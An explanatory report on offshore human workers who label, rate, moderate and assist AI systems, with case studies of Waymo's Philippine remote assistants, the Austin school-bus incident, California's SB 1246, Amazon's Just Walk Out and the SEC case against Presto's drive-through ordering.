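# Offshore human labor in AI oversight, and who answers for its errors

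## How people check AI systems, and why the work goes abroad

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch, check, correct or stop it, before or after its output takes effect. Companies often cite this oversight when they describe a product as safe, and European law requires it for some systems. Much of the work goes to contractors in Kenya, the Philippines, India and other countries far from the public affected by the results. The work is offshore when the people doing it are in a different country from the one where the public uses the system and its owner is based. These workers are part of a wider occupation, data work, which includes anyone paid to label data, rate a model's outputs, moderate content or assist a running AI system.

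### Where people come in

Most AI systems learn from examples that somebody has first matched with the right answer, a job called annotation or labelling. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) describes the usual tasks: outlining objects in street scenes for driving software, marking the sentiment or intent of a sentence for a language model, and transcribing and tagging speech. The Aapti Institute wrote it as the first of three reports for GIZ, the German government's development agency. Technology companies buy this work, and so do banks, insurers, health care and government agencies, including defence, according to The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026).

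Labelling shapes a system before it is used, so strictly speaking it is not oversight. A worker who outlines a pedestrian in a video frame has no contact with the car that later uses the trained system, and no way to stop it.

Rating is harder to classify, since it can serve either training or oversight. Once a model works, evaluators repeatedly score its answers for accuracy, safety and coherence, because performance drifts and new situations arise. If the scores go back into training, the evaluator is helping to build the next version. Scoring is oversight after the fact when the company uses it to find faults in a product already on the market and then repairs or withdraws the product. Neither use protects a user who has already received a bad answer.

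Other workers help a system while it runs. Waymo's agents in the Philippines, for example, give its robotaxis remote assistance, responding to requests for help from the vehicles while the software keeps driving. An arrangement has a human in the loop when the system cannot continue until a person supplies or approves something. *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, by Rani and Dhir of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, gives a more everyday example. Behind virtual assistants that their makers market as autonomous, workers may be checking the software's interpretation of a request or scheduling a meeting that it could not.

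People who help an AI system sometimes end up doing its work for it. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli divided data work into training AI, verifying its results and standing in for it. His best example of standing in appears in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, an account of a 2025 webinar. A company claimed to make smart surveillance cameras for European supermarkets, but some 120 people in a shared house in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, watched the pictures day and night. "They are the algorithm," Casilli said. These workers were making the judgments themselves, not overseeing a machine's. Workers can't always tell the difference, though. Joan Kinyua, who heads the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the same webinar that she was sure she had worked on that project, and she remembered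 labelling clips of shoppers taking goods off shelves and putting them back.

The remaining kind of work is reviewing decisions. A reviewer may recheck an automated refusal after a customer complains, or check a sample of past decisions for errors. Content moderation, which means deciding whether posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them, often works similarly, with software flagging a post and a person making the decision. Both jobs are oversight in the strict sense, since the reviewer can overturn what the software did. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, point out that companies also train their automated detection systems on moderators' decisions. A moderator who wrongly removes a post can therefore also teach the software to remove similar ones.

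### Down the chain

In his webinar talk, Casilli also traced a single job through its contractors. A company in the United States outsourced the recruitment of data workers to a Chinese platform, which passed it to a Japanese one, which passed it to a Spanish one. The Spanish platform found workers in France, and the data they produced went back to the United States.

Most chains have fewer links. The client company at the top owns the AI system and buys the human work through either an outsourcing firm or a work platform. An outsourcing firm, known in the trade as a BPO (business process outsourcing) firm, employs people, generally in an office, under team leaders and quality auditors. Examples include Sama, which is based in San Francisco and operates in Kenya and Uganda, and Teleperformance, a much larger Paris company with roots in call centres. A platform is closer to a marketplace.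 Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes how employers post tasks with a price attached, from labelling 100 photographs to marking the objects in an hours-long video. The workers are independent contractors, and SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinational companies, notes that they are paid only if the client approves the result.

Clients' instructions reach subcontracted workers unchanged, often through the client's own software. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, describes how Cognizant, an outsourcing firm, stopped moderating content for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2020. Cognizant left partly because of bad publicity about a moderation centre in Arizona and partly, on Ahmad's account, because Meta controlled the work so closely through its software that Cognizant could not move into more profitable work. In Hyderabad,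 most of the workforce moved to another large subcontractor, and Meta, which had never employed them, still controlled how they worked.

Accuracy targets are also passed down to workers, who told GIZ's researchers that they had to reach 98 or 99 per cent or face dismissal or extra hours. These rates depend on what counts as the correct answer. Casilli describes companies that collect many answers to the same task, keep the average and exclude the rest, so the only worker to answer correctly may be marked wrong.

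The documents workers receive contain less detail. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) draws on contracts obtained through the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, and it can apply to a firm with European operations even when the person lives in Africa. Five workers, three at Teleperformance and two at Sama, filed requests. Four got a contract or appointment letter, and two got their secrecy agreements, which nobody had given them when they were hired. One worker whose contract read "Swahili customer representative grade A" had in fact moderated content. Both firms tied up to 20 per cent of monthly salary to the "achievement of set targets", but no contract set out the targets. A Sama document on the scope of one moderator's work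 never used the words "content moderation".

The secrecy agreements were much more exact. They covered information about employees and the company's operations, bound workers for five years after they left, and allowed the company to seek a court order as well as money. Five people are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers worked with a moderators' union that is in dispute with these firms, but the documents came from the employers. They are also only the lowest contracts in the chain. The contract above them, between the client company and the outsourcing firm, would show who set the targets and who bears the cost of a mistake, but it remains private.

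Some of the secrecy has respectable reasons. A company with an unreleased model does not want competitors to hear about it, and Casilli also reports a technical argument that workers who discuss their tasks might coordinate their answers and bias the data. Casilli thinks hiding the workers and keeping them from organising are also aims in their own right.

Knowledge of the end use tends to stay at the top of the supply chain. African participants in GIZ's consultations said that workers draw boxes and polygons without learning what the dataset is for. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation in which Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data company.

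The other is the money and assets from which anyone might seek compensation, since liability stops at the contractor, or the client company argues that it does. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), the third report in the series, calls the result an "accountability vacuum" and argues that companies created it deliberately. The effect is easier to show than the intention, because a company that cared only about saving money would build much the same chain. GIZ drew its evidence from interviews and from consultations with people in labour organising, advocacy, research, journalism and policy, and it lists no client companies. The series is also inconsistent about whether Kenya has shielded technology platforms from liability for their subcontractors' working conditions. The third report refers to a 2024 business law that does so, while the first describes the shield as a proposed bill.

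### Why the work goes abroad

The first reason the work goes abroad is lower wages. Rani and Dhir put the median earnings of platform workers in developing countries at about $2 an hour. GIZ reports that contractors in the United States earned around $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for similar work for the same company.

Working hours are another reason the work goes abroad, especially for systems that run all night. Three in the morning in California is early evening in Manila. The Sama and Teleperformance contracts put workers on whatever shift a supervisor assigned in a round-the-clock operation, for at least 45 hours a week.

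Work also goes abroad because of language and existing outsourcing industries. India has a mature outsourcing sector, widespread English and many graduates who cannot find other work. The Philippines developed its call centres because of its English speakers and old ties to the United States, and French firms use Madagascar for similar reasons. But language does not always favour sending work abroad. One of the Sama documents contains a request for "high affinity and cultural awareness of political and social situations" in the market concerned, and Pidoux and colleagues observe that moderators in Africa mostly serve English-speaking markets elsewhere, under guidelines that fit the moderators' own societies badly.

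Finally, an outsourcing firm can hire and dismiss workers quickly. One worker at Sama had a one-year contract that was later renewed for one week, then for three months. Ahmad writes that more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract with Sama in 2026.

Governments want this work. Kenya promotes outsourcing as a remedy for youth unemployment, and several Southeast Asian states have included AI services in their growth plans. S4YE's *Working Without Borders* page, which summarises a World Bank study of online gig work, argues that such jobs offer flexible hours to women, young people, migrants and people with disabilities, and teach digital skills that may lead to better work. It also acknowledges that most of these jobs offer little or no protection and no clear career path. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, thought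 the study too readily presented these jobs as a good solution.

Workers' views of annotation depend on what other work they can get. Educated Venezuelans valued even a few dollars during the currency collapse because dollars held their value. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, distinguishes people who live mainly on annotation from women who use it to supplement informal income. Rani and Dhir found in an ILO survey that many workers hold degrees, but the tasks make little use of them. Kinyua started in 2017 with "a lot of faith in data labelling" and helped found an association when pay and rights got worse.

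Organised workers mostly want to keep their jobs and change the terms. Pidoux and colleagues say this about the African moderators' union, and the newest effort, a global network called Data Workers United, has a similar purpose. More than a hundred people joined the network's online launch in late November 2026, according to Dachwitz (2026) in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. One participant asked how to organise where no community of data workers exists yet. Dachwitz adds that secrecy clauses make organising harder because they often forbid people to talk about their work.

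### How many people

Nobody knows how many people do this work. The most widely cited estimate, 154 million to 435 million, comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, by Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023), who say that no reliable data sources exist. Du and Okolo give roughly that range as a count of "data laborers", but it covers online gig workers of every kind.

The lower end of the range is an estimate, based on web traffic, of how many people have registered on gig platforms; by the same method, only 60 million were active. The upper end starts from a survey that asked internet users in 17 countries whether they had done any short online task or job in the past year through a website or app, with a digital platform coordinating the payment. A freelance logo designer would answer yes, but a moderator on a monthly salary at an outsourcing firm would have good reason to answer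 no. The upper figure therefore includes a great many people who have nothing to do with AI and probably misses many who check AI systems for a living.

The World Bank's estimate of 435 million gig workers is also uncertain. It includes 106 million marginal workers, who spend under ten hours a week on gigs and earn less than a quarter of their income from them. When the World Bank team compared its results with Vietnam's official labour survey, its estimates for people who live mainly by gig work were fairly close, but its totals were more than four times too high. *How many online workers are there in the world?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) shows that registration also overstates work, since only about 14 million of 163 million freelancer profiles had ever obtained a job. Casilli, who is "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank range, speaks of probably 160 million workers in 2021,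 which is so close to the number of profiles that it may be based on it.

Narrower counts are scarce. GIZ estimates that tens of thousands of moderators in the Philippines work for Western platforms. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa. They identified 17 firms in the trade, ten of them with current operations on the continent, spread over 43 of its 55 countries. Oxford Economics (2025) valued the American annotation market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024 and expected it to almost quadruple by 2030. Scale AI paid for that study, and the forecast serves its interests. None of these figures separates people who check running systems from people who label training data.

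### Two wrongs, and the accountability gap

Suppose a moderator abroad, who has a three-month contract and a few seconds to judge each post, misreads a joke and takes down a shopkeeper's page. The moderator may have a grievance about pay, pace or disturbing posts elsewhere in the queue, and would bring it against an employer under labour law. The shopkeeper's grievance is the wrong decision and the sales lost because of it. The two grievances need separate remedies, since a pay rise for the moderator would not restore the shopkeeper's page.

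Writers on the subject often conflate the harm done to workers with the errors in their work. GIZ's "accountability vacuum" concerns harm to workers, as do the European supply-chain laws that its third report reviews. Ahmad, by contrast, complains that most private AI initiatives focus on harm to consumers and under-examine labour conditions. Claartje ter Hoeven, who studies European data workers at Utrecht University, told the WageIndicator webinar that quality suffers where working conditions are poor, and reviewers who get only seconds per item have little time to reconsider a decision. Even so, exploited reviewers are often right, and well-paid reviewers with plenty of time can still make mistakes.

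An accountability gap exists when someone harmed by a reviewer's error cannot find out who made it, have it corrected, or obtain redress from anyone. The contracting chain makes such a gap likely. Secrecy agreements hide the reviewer, who may not know what the work was for. The outsourcing firm has no contract with the injured person, and the client company can blame the outsourcing firm. When the work is done abroad, a court or regulator may also lack jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a matter and bind the parties. The gap can be avoided if the client company is held responsible for its contractors' decisions, because the injured person then doesn't need to know who made the error or in which country.

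Whether a gap exists in a particular case depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who did the checking, and where?
2. Did the company tell the public?
3. How did the company or its contractor train the workers and measure their work?
4. What happened when they were wrong?
5. Whom could an injured person, a court or a regulator make answer for it?

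## Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When a car needs help with a confusing scene, the remote assistant who responds may be in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. More is on record about these workers than about most people who check AI systems from abroad, because Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent written questions to Waymo and six other companies in February 2026 and published their replies. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, had every reason to present the arrangement well, but his reply was detailed. Some of it can be checked against a mistake that a remote assistant in Michigan made the month before, while helping a car in Texas.

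### How a request works

According to McNamara's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026, the driving software requests help when it meets an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The software compares the reply with its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent then returns to a general pool, and the next request can come from any other car.

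The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and McNamara writes that the software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. He cites a video in which a Waymo car received a suggested route but waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did.

Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car throughout its trip. Agents see only the scenes that the software has flagged as doubtful, so they can't catch a danger it has missed. McNamara adds that requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, which the software has to do alone. In Santa Monica, California, for example, a Waymo car braked but still struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent in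 Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

Remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from afar, is a different job from remote assistance and much more sensitive to delay. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour covers nearly four metres in a quarter of a second. If the video takes that long to reach a remote driver and the command takes as long to travel back, the car moves about eight metres before it responds, not counting the driver's reaction time. The same delay rarely matters when an assistant is telling a stationary car that a lane is closed.

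The two jobs overlap a little in practice. Tesla told Markey that its operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent in the United States prompt a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road to move out of the lane. The car creeps forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

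### Who answers

The public learned that some of Waymo's remote assistants were in the Philippines when Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2026. Waymo had already disclosed in a 2024 public post that people remotely assist its cars.

McNamara lists four sites, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in Philippine cities he doesn't name. About half of the agents are in the Philippines, where they work through contractors, also unnamed, under what he calls direct Waymo supervision. The Event Response Team, made up of the most experienced agents, works only from the United States. It deals with collisions, police, tow trucks and the data regulators require after a crash.

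Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published on the day of the letter, reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, including the response team, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The ratio exaggerates the load because some cars are parked or charging and no agent is assigned a fixed group of cars.

Mileage is a better guide. Waymo's cars were driving four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, there were 17 moving cars to each agent. Seventy people could not have been steering all of them, so on Waymo's own figures, agents can't normally be driving the cars in secret. It is much harder to tell from these figures how often agents help, because an agent who needs ten seconds for each request could answer hundreds in an hour.

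This was the situation in February, when Waymo operated in six cities. By August it was sending cars to 15 cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the ratio may have changed a good deal.

Agents in the Philippines need a valid Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo also requires five years without traffic violations, a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Every three months it tests a random 45 per cent of agents for drugs and alcohol. Trainees attend lectures on the driving software, shadow experienced agents, practise in simulations built from recorded events and handle live requests under supervision. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it alone, and recertify every six months. Those abroad also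 learn local road rules.

Waymo measures working agents on correctness and handling time, and supervisors check a sample of their answers. The two measures can conflict, because looking at a picture again takes time, and McNamara gives no target or score for either. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain before returning to live work. If someone notices the first error, this rule protects the public from an agent who would keep making it.

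In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audited the programme, spending several days at one of its facilities. McNamara reports that Waymo's practices met the industry's best-practice guide and that the work counted as remote assistance, not remote driving. The audit gives some reassurance about procedures, but the guide comes from an industry consortium, and McNamara reports no finding on how often agents answer correctly, in the Philippines or elsewhere.

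He says Waymo uses sites abroad because it plans to operate around the world at all hours, and because work moves automatically to another centre if one goes down. Sites spread across the United States could also provide much of that backup. Lower wages are an obvious further reason, but none of Markey's 14 questions was about pay, and the letter doesn't include a figure for Waymo's savings.

Waymo's strongest defence is its safety record. McNamara writes that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, the company had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the whole system, including any good or harm the remote agents did. It counts against any suggestion that remote assistance makes the cars more dangerous than ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure whether one group of agents makes more mistakes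 than another.

### What Markey found

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the results, mainly found that every company refused to disclose how often its agents step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it was immaterial because the software settles so many requests itself. May Mobility replied that companies don't count such sessions in a standard way, so their numbers could mislead. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies.

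May Mobility has a point, because software that requests help at the slightest doubt would look worse on a raw count than software that guesses, and it might well be safer. A regulator could address this by defining what counts as a session. Without numbers, nobody outside Waymo can check McNamara's assurance that requests per mile have fallen "materially". Waymo also treated its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although on the same day it published the two numbers needed to estimate it. More seriously, Waymo declined Markey's request to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part.

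Waymo was the only one of the seven with agents abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of agents held no American driving licence. Motional had a few agents who could not get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, because road rules differ. The argument is partly reasonable, since passing a driving test in Manila does not show that someone knows when drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus. Waymo responds that it trains its agents in local rules. An American licence is also an imperfect guarantee, because traffic laws vary by state and an agent licensed in one state may be helping a car in another.

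Markey's office puts more emphasis on the communications delay. At Waymo, the median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The office compares these figures with research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents in the Philippines don't drive, and the office concedes that neither research nor any federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds is also small compared with the several seconds an agent in any country needs to look and reply.

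Factors other than distance also cause delay. Signals from Motional's cars took 300 milliseconds to reach agents in the United States, longer than Waymo's median for the Philippines.

Worst-case delays are more concerning than typical ones. Markey asked for worst-case figures, but McNamara gave medians. At May Mobility, the usual delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds but the worst was 500, so a median can be far below the worst case. McNamara responds that a car without a stable connection will find a safe place and pull over. This deals with outdated advice, as long as there is somewhere to stop and the car can reach it unaided.

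The office also warns that work abroad may fall under foreign rules on data protection and cybersecurity, though it reports no breach. Waymo says it encrypts the connection, limits each agent's account to the tasks that agent is certified for, and bans personal devices from the operations floor. These measures don't determine what an American regulator could demand from a contractor's office in the Philippines.

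Some of Waymo's competitors use their remote assistants' location as a selling point. Bot Auto, a Houston trucking company, promised to keep all its remote assistants in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in that situation and stay stopped.

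An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

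The agent was in Novi, Michigan. Markey's office uses the incident to question whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The office never mentions Novi, although it cites the NTSB page that gives the location in a footnote. By the office's own account, the Waymo agents without American licences are the ones overseas, so this agent almost certainly had one. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because it would matter only if the bus had switched on its signals in the fraction of a second the picture took to arrive.

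The case shows that moving the work to the United States would not by itself prevent this sort of mistake. A single case can't establish that agents in the Philippines are as accurate as those in Michigan, and Waymo has not published the error rates needed to compare them. The mistake may have been caused by a poor image, a badly designed screen, a hurried agent or simple inattention, but the NTSB has not said which.

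The error also exposes a weakness in the claim, made by all seven companies, that their software would ignore dangerous advice. McNamara promises in the letter that the car will refuse an unsafe path, and the cyclist video shows how this works, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the agent was answering a factual question about the signals instead of suggesting a path. The software had sent the question because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. This reverses the usual pattern of automation bias, the tendency of people who supervise machines to accept a machine's wrong suggestions, because the car had correctly stopped before it accepted the agent's wrong answer.

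Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an evaluation in October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The Austin incident came a month later, and the safety researcher Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. Better bus detection would not be enough if the car still asks a remote agent and defers to the reply. Waymo might also have to change the question, the agent's display or the car's response, for example by making the car wait until the stop arms fold in.

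Investigators could reconstruct the exchange from two kinds of record. The bus had external cameras, including some on its stop arms that photograph passing vehicles, and the Austin school district had been reporting Waymo's violations since the start of the school year. The cameras could not have captured the question or the answer, so that record must have come from Waymo. McNamara writes that Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. Because both the district and the company took part in its investigation, the NTSB could match the car in Texas to the one-word answer typed or clicked in Michigan.

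Waymo's log would presumably have identified an agent in the Philippines just as well. Getting that person's account might have been harder, because they would work for a foreign contractor and American investigators have less power to compel testimony abroad. Without the cameras, there might have been no investigation. Waymo publishes full descriptions of the collisions it reports to NHTSA, but people outside the company can easily miss a wrong answer that causes no collision.

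So far the consequences have fallen on Waymo, not on a contractor. Waymo runs the cars and deals with regulators, so anyone hurt by a car would know to approach Waymo without having to identify the agent. That puts Waymo's passengers and other road users in a better position than the shopkeeper whose page a distant moderator removes. They would still need Waymo's records to prove that bad advice contributed to a crash. Secrecy about contractors also leaves it unclear whether a vendor in the Philippines would have to reimburse Waymo for an agent's mistake.

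The NTSB inquiry is still open. The agency has labelled its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the inquiry has since added another incident, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Unlike NHTSA, the NTSB has no enforcement powers, as Education Week (2026) noted, so it can only make recommendations.

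### What California's law covers

Dave Cortese, a California state senator, introduced SB 1246 mainly because of stalled robotaxis. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) quotes his complaint that the cars block firefighters and police, and that remote operators need no California licence and are "responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time". According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an early version of the bill would have required remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who attend incidents to be in the United States and hold a California licence. It would also have required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis.

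Under that version of the bill, Waymo could not have kept using its Philippine agents to handle requests from cars in California. The staffing rule would have been an even bigger change. Requiring one person for every three cars across Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, though the bill covered only vehicles in California.

The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and labour, consumer and first-responder groups supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Companies that make or run autonomous vehicles opposed it, as did the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. In its testimony, *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the foundation argued that the state's motor vehicle department was already finishing new rules after a long public consultation.

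The governor signed a narrower law, without the one-to-three ratio, on 30 September 2026. The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), mentions a location requirement only for remote drivers, starting on 1 July 2028. The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), confirms this. A remote driver must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle being driven.

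Two definitions determine whom the rule covers. A remote driver is someone outside the driver's seat who carries out "real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task fallback", which includes braking, steering and accelerating. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, and the fallback is what has to happen when the automated system can't continue. A remote assistant provides information or advice so that the car can resume its trip, or alerts it to the need to stop safely, and can give it new goals. The statute expressly excludes remote driving from remote assistance.

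Waymo's agents in the Philippines answer questions and suggest paths, while the software does the driving. This makes them remote assistants, so the law allows them to stay there. Staff who used Waymo's 2-mile-an-hour tool might count as remote drivers, but they already work in the United States, as do Tesla's operators. Based on what the seven companies told Markey, the location rule would not force any of them to move jobs.

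A lawyer could argue that the location rule also covers remote assistants, but the argument would be hard to win. The definitions apply to one chapter of the Vehicle Code, and the location rule is in another. The legislature also declared in its opening findings that people "providing remote input" to operating vehicles must be in the United States because of delay, and that phrase describes an assistant quite well. However, the legislature removed from the bill a requirement that named remote assistants and kept the one for remote drivers. Findings give the legislature's reasons for acting and do not usually create duties of their own.

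Other parts of the law do affect assistants. From July 2028, companies must have enough staff and network capacity for remote workers to respond immediately whenever someone requests their help, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the car off. A city or county can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician when the law requires it, and up to $10,000 for a car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. These penalties do not apply to the rule on where remote drivers must be. The required quarterly reports cover crashes, blocked roads and technicians' response times, but not how often remote assistants help, so the figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey can stay private.

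### The federal truck bill

Congress has considered a broader rule for automated commercial vehicles. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill, would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" for these vehicles to be in the United States or one of its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), which quotes the bill. The provision would cover the remote assistants California left out, but only those who help trucks, buses and similar vehicles operating across state lines.

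Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe the rest of the scheme in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Remote drivers would need commercial qualifications, and time spent monitoring an automated truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A new committee would advise on how many vehicles one remote worker can safely be responsible for, a question that California dropped along with its staffing ratio. Despite the article's title, the House has not passed the bill. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026.

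The bill has gone no further. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for the campaign group Transportation for America, Davis (2026) said that the full House had never debated or voted on it and was unlikely to in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Davis wants legislators to abandon the bill, but Rick Larsen, the Democrat Davis expects to lead the committee from January, wants to start the 2027 negotiations from it, so the location rule could return. Robotaxis would need separate legislation because another House committee is responsible for car safety. Peters and colleagues wrote in June that that committee's members had not agreed on a bill for automated cars.

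## Checkouts, drive-throughs and a shopping app sold as automatic

Waymo's cars drive themselves and occasionally send questions to its agents. Three other American products relied on people abroad much more than customers or investors understood: Amazon's checkout-free shops, Presto's drive-through ordering system and the shopping app Nate. The products' mistakes were usually small, such as the wrong burger or an extra yoghurt on a bill. But American authorities brought cases over Presto and Nate, and the filings quote what people inside the two companies knew about how much of the work humans did.

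### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In a shop with Just Walk Out, customers take what they want and leave without stopping at a till. Amazon (2024) explains that the system links each shopper to a payment method at the entrance, detects when a hand touches a product and adds the product to a virtual cart. Shoppers get a receipt after they leave.

In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India worked on Amazon's Just Walk Out system. Theo Wayt of The Information returned to the story a year later, in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, after a garbled version had gone viral. The workers labelled images and video to train the software and double-checked some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the original report's finding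 that the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

The 70 per cent figure counts reviews, not purchases. If a full basket sometimes took several reviews, people checked less than 70 per cent of purchases.

Amazon published its denial under the heading "Is Just Walk Out or Dash Cart driven manually by people in India?" (Dash Cart is its smart shopping trolley.) It said the technology does not rely on people watching remotely. Its staff label and annotate shopping data, it wrote, but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", which the software produces automatically. Amazon didn't say in the post how many reviews the staff do or where they work. It had also disputed The Information's headcount, while acknowledging that staff validate some transactions. A spokesperson later said this happened in a small minority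 of shopping visits, when the software could not determine the purchase.

Labelling and validating can look the same to the worker. Suppose a shopper picks up two yoghurts and puts one back. If a worker in India sees the clip a month later and marks one yoghurt as returned, the answer helps to train the next version of the software but doesn't change the shopper's bill. If the worker sees it before Amazon charges the shopper, the answer determines whether the shopper pays for one yoghurt or two. The worker is overseeing the system only in the second case. A single review could also serve both purposes, as a content moderator's decision can.

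Amazon's wording is consistent with people validating many purchases, since they could review recorded clips rather than live video and correct receipts that software had generated. The denial also came almost two years after the period The Information described, so reviews may have fallen sharply in between. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to publish how many bills a person confirmed or changed before the customer paid.

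### Presto's drive-through orders

The evidence on Presto is much better because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, investigated the company. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the company's product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-throughs. The software turned the driver's speech into text. An agent at another site, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the driver.

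The original version, which Presto began installing in September 2022, needed an agent for every order. A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, could complete some orders without an agent, but agents still entered about 70 per cent of orders. Most restaurants using Presto's own technology kept the original version until at least December 2023.

Presto claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that more than 95 per cent of orders went through without intervention. That rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so it could exceed 95 per cent even if agents abroad typed in every order.

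In October 2022 a Presto executive advised colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. Another objected in January 2023 that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95 per cent when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the investigation, and its first correction was also misleading. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70 per cent of orders needed an agent. Four weeks later it explained that this figure applied only to the few trial sites, and that at most other sites it was 100 per cent. Even the rate for restaurant staff turned out to average 85 per cent.

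The SEC also objected that Presto had described another company's technology as its own. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from Hi Auto. For almost a year, Presto sold the service as automatic while its executives knew that Hi Auto used human agents to some extent but had no detailed idea how much.

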